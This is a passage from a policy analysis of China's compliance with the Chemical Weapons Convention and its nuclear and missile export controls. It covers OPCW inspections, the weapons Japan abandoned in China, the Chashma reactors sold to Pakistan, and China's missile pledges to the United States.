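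The government gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate over what they see, and it can cover sensitive equipment and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. But it must let them into the disputed site within 108 hours after they land. Staff at a small laboratory could remove a good deal of evidence in that time.

As of October 2025, no OPCW member had ever requested a challenge inspection, in China or anywhere else. The OPCW's staff cannot start one. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (OPCW, 2025), delivered that month, reminded members that only they can act on allegations of chemical weapons use.

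The United States has voiced doubts about China for more than two decades, but says it prefers to try diplomacy first and keeps challenge inspections in reserve. It probably also holds back because an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and because an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused, as Washington learned in 1993 when a search of the Chinese ship *Yinhe* for chemical weapons ingredients found none. Nobody has tested whether China would admit inspectors to a site it had not chosen to declare.

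### What a clean inspection establishes

A routine inspection is designed to check MIIT's first standard finding, that the declaration matched the company's activities. Inspectors can see whether a plant's equipment suits its declared product, whether stocks and records agree, and whether samples contain anything suspicious. Because a visit is always possible, a manager who diverts chemicals runs a real risk of being caught.

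A 24-hour visit cannot prove the second finding, that the company has done nothing the treaty prohibits. A more reasonable reading is that inspectors found no sign of a violation in the areas they saw. A plant that makes many products in batches could have made something else in March and be making dyes again by November, although leftover traces and gaps in the records might reveal this.

Routine inspections show even less about undeclared sites. In 2010 the US government cited a spill of nitrogen mustard at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory, according to NTI. Nitrogen mustard is a Schedule 1 blistering agent that has also been used as a cancer drug. Even if the factory made it only briefly as a step towards another product, China should have declared it. The case became known because of an accident, and a drug manufacturer's mistake would explain it as well as a weapons programme would.

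Syria is a much graver example. The OPCW verified in January 2016 that Syria had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. In May 2026, after the Assad government had fallen, OPCW experts confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons from that government's time in power, according to the letter that Erath reproduced. The OPCW's careful checks of Syria's declaration had not revealed these undeclared weapons.

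No comparable evidence exists against China, but the same logical limit applies. China's permit rules also cover smaller producers, though they narrow the gap only where provincial officials have found the firms.

### China's former weapons programme and its military institute

When China joined the CWC in 1997, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had dismantled it. It also declared small plants for making chemical warfare agents, and NTI reports that their destruction has been verified. China declared no chemical weapons stockpile. The OPCW counts eight countries that declared one, including a country that keeps its name secret. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* identifies that country as South Korea.

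The Arms Control Association also misreads the figures when it writes that more than 500 OPCW inspections have verified the dismantling of the Chinese programme. Most of those inspections were at civilian plants, and inspecting a civilian plant does not show what happened to an old nerve agent plant. The evidence for dismantling comes from the far fewer visits to the declared weapons plants. Chinese totals do not show these visits separately. The 475 Article VI inspections and 146 abandoned-weapons inspections already add up to the full 621.

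In its compliance report for 2001, the US government concluded that China had an active offensive research programme and possibly a hidden stockpile. By 2005 it said it lacked the information to tell whether such research was going on. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had fully accounted for the agents it had once made. A year later it judged that China had accurately declared its past programme, including what it had produced and what had happened to it. That judgement is better evidence than China's assurances, because the US had its own intelligence and no wish to make China look good.

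China's single permitted facility for Schedule 1 chemicals is in the military's Institute of Chemical Defence. The treaty limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres and China's total holdings of these chemicals to one tonne, and inspectors can check both limits. In June 2019 the OPCW also made what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a "technical visit" to the facility.

The visit shows that China will let foreign officials into a sensitive military institute, at least when the visit is arranged in advance and the building has already been declared. The institute had its own reasons to cooperate, since one of its laboratories gained OPCW approval in 1998 to analyse samples from inspections and must pass the OPCW's regular tests to keep it. Neither the visit nor the approval is evidence about work in other military laboratories, and the more recent American doubts concern research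 of that kind.

### The chemical weapons Japan left behind

Japan's army used chemical weapons widely in China between 1937 and 1945 and buried or dumped large numbers of them when it lost the war. China says the abandoned weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. The CWC requires the country that abandoned such weapons to destroy them with its own money, staff and technology. China must provide "appropriate cooperation", which in practice means helping to dig up the shells, storing them and hosting the destruction sites. OPCW inspectors check the work.

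By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 abandoned chemical weapons and Japan 153,665. Japan had destroyed 118,620, about 77%, up from 65,903 in March 2023. The OPCW attributes the faster progress to four large detonation chambers at Haerbaling, the main burial site in north-eastern China, and to mobile equipment in two cities.

The 77% covers only weapons that the two governments have found and declared. Estimates of how many Japan left behind range from about 350,000 (Arms Control Association) to 700,000 (NTI). Japan has missed four deadlines, the first in 2007 and the latest in 2022, and the current plan ends in 2027. China blames a lack of effort. Its delegation to the OPCW said in November 2026 that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). NTI also mentions cost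 overruns and allegations of corruption. The work is dangerous too. In May 2026, shells ruptured and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to an Anadolu Agency report reprinted by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2026).

As both the host of these inspections and the injured party, China wants the OPCW to "strengthen political review, supervision, and verification" of Japan's work on the abandoned weapons and to set aside enough money for it. It has invited the Director-General and Executive Council delegations to see the sites. For its own factories, by contrast, it wants inspections that place no extra burden on industry. This difference is not improper, since the weapons are Japan's responsibility and China's people have suffered from them. But the abandoned-weapons inspections are weak evidence of how China responds to scrutiny, because they mainly expose Japan's delay.

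### Inspections during the pandemic

COVID-19 interrupted OPCW inspections in many countries, and China's border controls were among the strictest and longest-lasting. In early 2022 China and the OPCW agreed on a temporary arrangement, and inspectors made 15 visits that year, 14 to Schedule 2 plants and one to a Schedule 1 facility. The two sides put off all inspections of Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants, which mattered less. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, inspections of every type returned to their earlier level from the start of 2023.

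The gap was longer for abandoned weapons. Destruction at Haerbaling resumed in 2021, but according to the ministry, OPCW inspectors did not return to such sites in person until April 2023. They carried out one inspection online in October 2022. Japan and China therefore destroyed weapons for more than a year with no international inspector on site. The risk was modest, because each government had an interest in checking the other's count. A video link would be a poorer substitute at an ordinary factory, where the company and its government may both want inspectors to find no violations.

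The episode shows that inspectors' access depends on visas, flights and quarantine rules that the host country controls. China accepted a partial arrangement while its borders were nearly closed, and full inspections followed within weeks of their reopening, so this does not show that China used the pandemic to avoid inspection.

### American doubts and China's reply

Since 2021 the US government has said that it cannot certify China's compliance with the CWC. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) distinguishes a "violation", where the department has concluded that a state broke its obligations, from a "compliance concern", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) lists Burma, Iran,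 Russia and Syria as non-compliant and places China in the weaker category.

The concern is about pharmaceutical-based agents. These are medicines or related compounds, such as the painkiller fentanyl, that could knock out or kill people if sprayed as an aerosol. The department says scientists at an unnamed Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military uses of these agents. It adds that other Chinese organisations do military research on animal venoms and marine toxins.

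The April 2025 edition went a little further, saying that the Chinese military had expressed interest in funding the development and production of such agents for "a range of operational applications" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The newspaper's summary, that China "appears to be violating" the treaty, is stronger than the passages it quoted. Interest in funding a weapon is worrying, but it does not prove that anyone developed one. The CWC also permits research on toxic chemicals for medicine and protection, and the published evidence does not rule out either purpose.

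In talks in November 2023, China repeated that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, but this did not address the American claim about military research. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about that year's findings on Chinese arms control compliance, an embassy spokesman dismissed them.

The exchange reflects a legal dispute over what the CWC allows for law enforcement. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for that purpose, including riot control, if their types and quantities suit it. In 2021 CWC members decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement. China opposed the decision, arguing in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that the treaty lets each state choose its own methods of policing. Under that reading, a government could openly develop and stock these chemicals for its police, and outsiders would find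 it much harder to tell a police programme from a military one.

Routine inspections can do little to resolve the question. Fentanyl is not on the treaty's schedules, and a laboratory working with grams of it falls far below the threshold for inspecting an ordinary organic chemical plant. China's foreign ministry says that all past inspections have confirmed strict compliance, but inspectors had no occasion to look at the research that worries the United States. A challenge inspection could cover that research, but the United States has not asked for one.

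### What China wants from the OPCW

China wants to change how the OPCW inspects industry. In a position paper for the treaty's 2023 review conference, it asked for more efficient inspections, better assessment of each plant's risk and "geographical balance". Balance could mean several things, because China receives more inspectors than any other member but fewer for each plant. A stricter focus on risk would suit both China and other members if it moved effort away from low-risk factories, but it could also help a host government that wanted fewer visits. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) repeats the call for reform, and MIIT said that its vice-minister, Xiong Jijun, raised the subject with the OPCW's Director-General in Beijing in September 2026.

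China has been far less cooperative when the OPCW tries to identify who used chemical weapons. In June 2018, after repeated attacks in Syria, members voted to let the organisation name those responsible. China and 23 other states voted against. China also opposed decisions censuring Syria in 2020 and 2021, and it voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row from 2018 because the budget funded the investigations. It argues that the investigation team has no basis in the treaty, that its work is not impartial, and that some countries exploit such cases for political ends.

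The objection about procedure has some basis, because the CWC sets out its own process for investigating alleged use and members created the new team by a divided vote. But China favours a return to deciding by consensus, which would let any member block a finding, including the member under suspicion. The OPCW has since identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of the attacks, and says that Syria's former government continually tried to mislead it about the extent of the country's secret weapons programme.

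## Conditions of supply in China's nuclear export rules

A condition of supply is something a buyer must promise, or must already have done, before the seller's government will license an export. The foreign government's guarantee in China's chemical rules is a simple example, and China's nuclear rules contain several others. Since 2006, the nuclear rules have required most buyers' countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material that China did not sell them. China has nevertheless kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

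### From one plant to a whole country

At a minimum, Article III of the NPT requires China to sell nuclear material and specially designed equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. The treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, so this rule also covers sales to India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined. The safeguards need only cover the imported plant and the material in it, so the buyer can run a weapons programme elsewhere in the country without putting China in breach.

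The treaty does not list the equipment that counts as specially designed. The Zangger Committee's members agreed on a "trigger list" of exports that trigger the duty to require safeguards. In a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication of 30 October 1997* (1997), China told the IAEA that it would follow this list but reserved the right to use its own discretion in interpreting and applying the procedures.

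The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets stricter conditions. According to Hu (1994), a political scientist who studied China's nuclear exports, its members met in Warsaw in 1992, adopted a list of 65 dual-use items and agreed to demand full-scope safeguards from every customer without nuclear weapons. These safeguards require a buyer to open all its nuclear material to the IAEA, including material it mined or made itself.

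The stricter condition addresses two weaknesses of safeguards on a single plant. Imported fuel for a power station can free a country's own uranium for bombs, and engineers can use what they learn at an inspected reactor in an uninspected laboratory. The condition burdens countries that want electricity but will not give up their weapons, and companies that want to sell to them.

### The rules of 1997

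Before joining the IAEA in 1984, China supplied heavy water, which some reactors need, to Argentina and India without safeguards. From 1986 it said that three principles governed its nuclear exports: peaceful use only, IAEA safeguards, and no transfer to a third country without China's consent. But it had no published nuclear control list. The only nuclear material Hu found on the general export list was heavy water, which China classed as a chemical. China's nuclear industry handled its own exports, largely outside the trade ministry's control.

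In May 1996, after the discovery that a Chinese firm had sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium, China pledged to stop helping nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. A year later the State Council made the pledge a domestic order in its *Circular of the State Council Concerning the Relevant Issues in Strict Implementation* (1997). The circular barred Chinese departments and companies from supplying unsafeguarded facilities with nuclear goods or dual-use equipment, cooperating with them, or exchanging specialists and technical information with them. Only the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and other companies chosen by the government could export nuclear materials, equipment and technology.

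The circular also covered countries that, like Pakistan, were outside the NPT and had only some facilities under safeguards. Before selling to a nuclear facility in such a country, an exporter had to ask the China Atomic Energy Authority whether the facility was under IAEA safeguards. The buyer's government had to certify the end use and guarantee that nothing supplied would be transferred to an unsafeguarded site. It had to give a similar guarantee even if the buyer was not a nuclear facility.

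This arrangement was weak because the circular treated the atomic energy authority and CNNC as one body, so the country's main nuclear exporter was checking its own customers. According to *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (Xu, 2019), the government separated them in the reorganisation that began in 1998. Xu works at a research institute owned by CNNC, though he is frank about several other gaps in the system.

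The circular was an interim measure. On 10 September 1997 the State Council issued the Regulations on the Control of Nuclear Export, which covered reactors, nuclear materials and the technology that goes with them. The original terms appear in the US State Department's *China's Nuclear and Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998). Only units designated by the State Council could export. The recipient's government had to give four assurances:

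- It would use the goods only for peaceful purposes.
- It would accept IAEA safeguards.
- It would protect nuclear material physically against theft and sabotage.
- It would not pass the goods on without China's approval.

China could suspend exports if the recipient broke its commitments or if a danger of proliferation arose. From the start, China's control list was in substance the same as the trigger list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not joined. However, China set a less strict condition for sales than the group's members did.

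Penalties were the least developed part of the rules. The 1997 text provided only that violators would be punished under the relevant laws, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Updates Nuclear Export Regulations*. The government may have seen little need for a scale of fines because there were so few authorised exporters and all of them answered to the state.

### Dual-use goods and a borrowed list

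Unlike reactor vessels, vibration-test equipment and high-strength aluminium have many uses and are sold by ordinary manufacturers, so the Chinese State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Control of Nuclear* (1998) let any company export nuclear dual-use goods if it registered with the trade ministry and obtained a licence for the sale. The buyer had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosions or in unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, and not to transfer them without China's permission. If a buyer broke a promise, the ministry had to suspend or revoke the licence, whereas the rules for reactors and nuclear material only gave officials the right to suspend.

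American negotiators had pressed for these dual-use rules before a summit in October 1997. Chinese officials replied that a control list was complicated to draw up and that getting the ministries to agree on it was even harder. Dick Stratford, one of the Americans, suggested using the NSG's list, which the IAEA had already published in Chinese, but the officials said they could not slavishly copy others. China's list came out the following spring. Its entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations", according to *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf 2004), testimony to Congress by the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation.

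The anecdote may be embellished. According to the US State Department's 1998 account, China issued an interim dual-use list in June 1997 that was already the same in substance as the NSG's, so much of the copying would have come before the conversation. Either way, borrowing the list saved China years of technical work and meant that Chinese and foreign exporters needed licences for the same goods.

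A matching list is only weak evidence of effective control. In *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998*, Cupitt and Murayama (1999) used 72 questions to assess how closely China's system matched international practice. They warned that a high score does not necessarily mean a system is effective. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union had controlled its exports very strictly but would have scored badly.

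### Why China joined one group before the other

China turned down an early invitation to join the NSG. According to Hu, it regarded the group as a cartel of industrialised countries that pursued nonproliferation at the expense of nuclear energy in poorer countries. He added that Chinese leaders would have had trouble explaining at home why they should follow Western rules while Western governments denied China advanced technology. In early 1994, he thought China was unlikely to join either nuclear supplier group soon.

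In 1995, during talks on putting a stalled US-China nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, the United States asked China to join either the Zangger Committee or the NSG. China chose the Zangger Committee and joined on 16 October 1997. Wolf called the reason obvious. China was supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma. The reactor would be under IAEA safeguards, which was enough for the NPT and the Zangger Committee. The NSG required safeguards on the buyer's whole nuclear programme, which Pakistan did not accept.

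This is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, and Wolf declined to answer for Beijing when a congressman asked him what China gained by joining the NSG. But China's later behaviour supports his reading. In 2002 China showed interest in how the NSG treated existing contracts, and in late 2003 its officials in Vienna were asking how the "grandfather clause" worked, which lets a new member complete agreements and contracts made before joining. The clause allowed China to join without giving up a second reactor at Chashma.

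China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines once admitted and to write full-scope safeguards into its law, or to impose them by administrative order if the legislation was late. Members admitted China at their meeting that May. Lucas noted in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that this brought all five recognised nuclear powers into the group. By then, China had already signed the contract for the second Chashma reactor.

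### What changed in 2006 and 2007

China's State Council revised its nuclear export regulations on 9 November 2006, as China had promised, about two and a half years after the country joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The revised Article 5 requires the recipient's government to have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA. The only exception is for countries with voluntary safeguards agreements, meaning the other recognised nuclear powers.

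Under a condition added by the State Council, a country that receives Chinese uranium enrichment technology must also assure China that it will not use the technology, or any plant based on it, to enrich uranium above 20% without China's agreement. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons about 90%. When the United States backed China's application, it wanted support for a ban on further transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It also wanted suppliers to insist that buyers accept the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. The revised regulations "strictly restrict" enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water exports but do not ban them, and they do not require the protocol.

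The State Council also authorized customs officers to question whether a shipment needed a licence, and extended the rules to gifts, exhibitions and scientific cooperation. A firm that illegally exports listed technology now faces a fine of one to five times the value of the deal. If the deal is worth less than 50,000 yuan (about US$6,400 at the time), the fine is between 50,000 and 250,000 yuan. Illegal exports of nuclear materials and equipment fall under the Customs Law.

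China's State Council issued the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Control of Nuclear Dual-Use* (2007) two months later. Buyers now had to promise to use the goods, and any copies of them, only for the purpose they had declared. The revision also introduced a full catch-all control, under which an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or ought to know, that the item carries a proliferation risk.

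China had claimed a catch-all power in October 1997, when its ambassador told the Zangger Committee that officials could refuse to license unlisted goods. The 1998 regulations also let ministries place a specific unlisted item under temporary control. Both powers relied on the government to spot the danger, whereas the 2007 rule made exporters responsible for spotting it too. The 2007 rule would have mattered in the ring magnets case, where Chinese officials had questioned whether the magnets were controlled at all, because they were on no international list. In a later dual-use case that Xu describes, the Ministry of Commerce refused licences for variable-frequency drives, which can run enrichment centrifuges as well as factory motors, because of the destination, the quantity, the specifications and the lack of information about the buyer.

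The revised nuclear export regulation introduced full-scope safeguards for reactors, nuclear material and other trigger-list goods, while the revised dual-use regulation introduced the catch-all. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes both changes to the two revisions together. A dual-use buyer still only has to keep the goods out of unsafeguarded nuclear work, so a Pakistani factory can legally buy a controlled machine tool from China if it gives the required assurances.

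The general dual-use regulation of 2024 has since replaced the dual-use regulations. The foreign ministry's August 2025 list of laws still includes the 2006 version of the nuclear export regulations.

### The reactors in Pakistan

The table applies each set of rules to the same transaction, the sale to Pakistan of a power reactor that will itself be under IAEA safeguards.

| Rule | Force | Safeguards required on | Applies to China from | Is the sale allowed? |
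|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article III | Treaty | The supplied plant and its material | 1992 | Yes |
| Zangger Committee list | Political commitment | The same | October 1997 | Yes |
| China's 1997 regulations | Domestic law | The same | September 1997 | Yes |
| NSG guidelines | Political commitment | All the buyer's nuclear material | May 2004 | Only under an agreement or contract made before China joined |
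| China's 2006 regulations | Domestic law | All the buyer's nuclear material | November 2006 | No, as written |

The first Chashma reactor broke none of these rules, and the second was the kind of deal the grandfather clause was meant to cover. The United States disliked the second deal but accepted that it was exempt, and China promised to give the NSG the details.

At the House Committee on International Relations' hearing *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China might one day justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted the scope of the existing contract put in writing before China was admitted. Another member, Nick Smith, asked repeatedly whether a deal like Chashma would break the rules if China made it after joining. Wolf replied that the existing contract would be grandfathered, but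 did not say whether a new one would break the rules.

China went on to supply more reactors. The Chashma plant now has four, connected to the grid between 2000 and 2017. Two larger ones at Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*.

China maintains that all its nuclear exports to Pakistan are grandfathered, Huang reported in *Arms Control Today*. This argument depends on what counts as an earlier agreement. The two countries have cooperated on civil nuclear energy since 1987, and Wolf described the NSG's exemption as covering "agreements" as well as contracts. If a general promise to cooperate counts as an agreement, a reactor ordered decades later can be treated as part of it.

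Other members have objected that this reading would leave the rule with no effect. In 2010 the US government said that the third and fourth Chashma reactors went beyond the cooperation the NSG had accepted in 2004, and that China would need an exemption agreed by all members. China did not seek one. The US position was awkward because in 2008 the US had persuaded the NSG to exempt India, which also refuses full-scope safeguards. However, the Indian exemption went through the NSG, where any member could have blocked it.

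The American objection is stronger. A grandfather clause exists so that a new member does not have to break a contract, and a framework that allows unlimited future reactors would permanently exempt Pakistan from the full-scope condition. The newest reactor, Chashma-5, is the hardest to justify under the clause. CNNC and Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed their cooperation agreement on it in November 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*, thirteen years after China joined the NSG. The reactor uses the Hualong One design, which Chinese companies developed after 2004.

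China's domestic law raises a separate problem, because Article 5 of the 2006 regulations has no exception for earlier contracts. Under Article 22, a treaty with different terms prevails over the regulations, but the NSG's guidelines are not a treaty, so the group's grandfather clause does not override the Chinese text. Officials might reply that new rules do not normally apply to earlier agreements, or that the State Council, which decides exports of major importance to foreign policy, can approve what it likes under regulations it wrote. China does not publish its nuclear export licences, so outsiders cannot tell which argument, if either, its officials relied on.

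Iran, unlike Pakistan, met the formal condition of supply, because as an NPT member it had a full-scope safeguards agreement. China nevertheless suspended plans to build two reactors there in 1995. In 1997, under American pressure, it promised to stop nuclear cooperation with Iran and cancelled a uranium conversion plant. With both countries, China's wider diplomatic interests mattered more than whether the buyer met the condition.

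The NSG can do little about it. It works by consensus, so China could block any finding against itself, and the group has no penalty to impose.

China is still supplying reactors to Pakistan. Builders poured the first concrete for Chashma-5 in December 2024, and Chinese credit is paying for most of the estimated $4.8 billion cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. The World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* lists six Chinese-supplied reactors in operation and one under construction as of 1 October 2026.

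The IAEA's Board of Governors unanimously approved a safeguards agreement for Chashma-5, Pakistan's foreign office said in ARY News' *IAEA approves safeguards agreement for Chashma Nuclear Power Plant Unit-5* (2026). The approval lets inspectors check the plant, as the NPT requires, but it does not settle whether China should have sold it. Pakistan needs a new agreement for the new reactor because it does not have full-scope safeguards, which would have covered the plant automatically.

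### Safeguards inside China

China imposes stricter safeguards obligations on most of its nuclear customers than the NPT imposes on China. A Hualong One reactor in Karachi must be under safeguards, while an identical reactor in China is covered only if China volunteers it. Under the agreement that the IAEA's board approved in September 1988, China lists civilian facilities it is willing to have inspected, and the IAEA chooses among them. Military sites are excluded, and China can withdraw facilities from the list. Inspections under such an agreement can confirm that material at a chosen plant is where China says it is, but they were never meant to show how much plutonium or enriched uranium China has for weapons, and they cannot do so.

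China also agreed in November 1991 to report its exports and imports of nuclear material to the IAEA, and in July 1993 it extended this commitment to nuclear equipment and the non-nuclear materials that reactors use. These reports are useful mainly for checking other countries, because the IAEA can investigate if China reports a shipment that the buyer has not declared.

China's additional protocol, in force since 2002, serves the same purpose. In states without nuclear weapons, such protocols give inspectors more information and wider access to look for hidden activities. China's protocol mainly requires it to report nuclear trade and cooperation with those states, and does not cover its weapons programme. In 2002 China also issued domestic rules on safeguards for nuclear imports, exports and foreign cooperation, which required the companies involved to supply the information the government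 now had to report to the IAEA.

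## How a political pledge on missiles became a regulation

China's missile export regulations of August 2002 grew out of promises to the United States rather than a treaty. China made these promises between 1991 and 2000, each time in return for relief from American sanctions.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier group for missiles, in April 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. In 1993 they widened it to cover missiles for any weapon of mass destruction, according to the US Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*. The MTCR had 35 members at the end of 2022. The regime has two documents: an Annex that lists the controlled items and Guidelines on when to allow their export.

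The regulation's key threshold comes from China's 1994 promise and covers missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994) traced both numbers to the 1980s. Intelligence agencies thought a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile.

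Category I of the Annex covers complete missiles above the threshold and their major subsystems, such as rocket stages. The Guidelines call for a "strong presumption" that members will refuse to export these. Category II covers other parts, materials and equipment, many of them dual-use, and members decide most of these sales case by case. The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, although they can also deliver nuclear weapons. China, which had missiles to sell and an ageing air force, thought this exclusion unfair.

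### Three pledges and what they bought

The table draws on *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a study for the US Congress, and on China's 2003 white paper.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 (orally), February 1992 (in writing) | To act in line with the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" | Waived sanctions of June 1991 on two Chinese companies |
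| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg at least 300 km | Waived sanctions of August 1993 |
| November 2000 | That it had no intention of helping any country, "in any way", to develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons; to publish export rules and a control list | Waived sanctions, resumed processing satellite export licences and agreed to discuss extending a space launch agreement |

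Satellites mattered because Chinese companies earned money by launching American ones, and each launch needed a US export licence. One of the companies sanctioned in 1991, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, was also China's commercial launch company.

### The M-11 dispute

China designed the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, mainly for export. Its reported range was 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, so China argued that it fell below the 300-kilometre threshold. The United States replied that the missile would fly further than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. The American reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the buyer chooses the warhead.

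The two governments left this disagreement unresolved when they made their first deal. In November 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker told reporters that Chinese officials had said the pledge would cover the M-11. China did not say so explicitly in its commitments, though Wolfsthal points out that the Chinese knew how Washington understood them.

According to Kan, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992, nine months after its written pledge. The US government's formal findings were more cautious. In August 1993 it imposed sanctions over M-11 components, which are Category II items. As of September 1996 it had not determined that China had supplied complete missiles to any country since a 1987 sale to Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A finding that Pakistan had received complete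 missiles would have required heavier sanctions, so Washington had a reason to avoid making that finding.

Two months before the delivery, the United States had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Wolfsthal suspected that the M-11 transfer was a response, while Kan thinks China had probably planned it already. Chinese officials refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the F-16 sale, which they said broke a 1982 American promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Wolfsthal rejected most of China's case on missiles but agreed that the United States had a double standard, because it sold advanced aircraft while criticising missile exports.

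The 1994 pledge adopted the method of measurement America wanted by using the words "inherently capable". Even so, China's foreign minister and his aides did not mention the M-11 or concede that it was above the threshold.

It was also unclear whether China had promised anything about components. The 1994 wording covered only complete missiles. In 1996 the State Department said China was committed to both the Guidelines and the Annex, but a Senate committee reported in September 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the Guidelines. Without the Annex, China would have had a policy on missile parts but no agreed list of those parts. It was unclear, too, whether China followed the 1993 revision of the Guidelines, which came after its first pledge and extended the presumption of refusal to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

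The pledge of November 2000 covered components better, since help "in any way" includes parts and know-how. But it left out cruise missiles and missiles meant only for chemical or biological weapons, and it said only that China had "no intention" of helping, which is weaker than a promise not to help.

China and the United States soon disagreed about old contracts. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said China should stop "grandfathering" deals signed before the pledge. An exception for those deals is hard to reconcile with the pledge's words "in any way". China later argued for a similar exception for its reactors in Pakistan, but there it could at least cite a grandfather clause in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

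China also had a complaint, because it did not regain the launch business it had hoped for. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for selling missile technology to Pakistan, which under US law also blocked satellite exports to China. The space launch agreement expired at the end of that year. Washington considered the sanctions justified by continuing Chinese sales.

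### The regulations of August 2002

The State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002) took effect on 22 August, 21 months after China had promised them. The government published them three days later, just before the US deputy secretary of state arrived in Beijing to prepare for a presidential summit. In *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, Liu (2002), the foreign ministry's senior arms control official, denied that the visit had influenced the date and said the government had issued the rules when they were ready.

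Xinhua's *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002) has 24 articles, none of which mentions the MTCR or China's pledges. The regulations' stated purposes are to strengthen export control and to protect state security and the public interest. They cover exports through gifts, exhibitions, technical cooperation and services as well as sales.

The control list has two parts. Part I covers ballistic and cruise missiles, rockets, drones and the items specially designed for them. These fall under China's arms export regulations, so only designated arms companies may sell them. Part II covers dual-use items. A company exporting these for civilian use must register with the trade ministry and apply for a licence. If the buyer wants them for military purposes, the arms export rules apply instead.

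An applicant for a Part II licence must submit the contract, the technical specifications and certificates naming the end user and end use. The buyer must guarantee that it will use the goods only as declared and will not pass them on without the Chinese government's consent. The trade ministry has 45 working days to decide, alone or with other ministries and the military. It must send cases that significantly affect state security or the public interest to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Those cases have no deadline. If a buyer breaks its guarantee or a risk of proliferation appears, the ministry must suspend or revoke the licence.

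Article 16 is a catch-all control for missile goods. China introduced it more than four years before it wrote a full catch-all for nuclear dual-use goods. Article 16 applies when an exporter knows or should know that the buyer will use an item "directly" in a programme to develop missiles for weapons of mass destruction. The word "directly" makes it narrower than the 2007 nuclear rule, which requires only a proliferation risk. For example, a company that sells unlisted electronics to a trading firm could argue that it knew of no direct use in a missile. Officials can also place specific unlisted items under temporary control.

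Unlicensed exporters can face prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or revealing state secrets. In less serious cases the ministry can confiscate their illegal income, fine them one to five times that amount and suspend or cancel their right to trade abroad. Officials who abuse their powers or take bribes can also face prosecution.

### How the rules compare with the MTCR

Liu said that China's list included some items that the MTCR's did not, and omitted a very small number of the MTCR's items because China did not have them or because its experts "do not know exactly what they are". *China's Export Controls*, a 2005 analysis from the Arms Control Association, describes the two lists as virtually identical.

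The policy for using the list was less similar. Kan notes that the regulations contain no strong presumption against exporting Category I items, or any items that officials judge to be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Huang (2012) wrote in *Bridging the gap*, a study published by the British government, that China does follow a "presumption of denial", because exporters need specific approval and a licence. The text of the regulations supports Kan, because it requires exporters to apply for a licence but does not instruct officials to normally refuse one, as a presumption of denial would. Officials may still follow such a presumption in practice.

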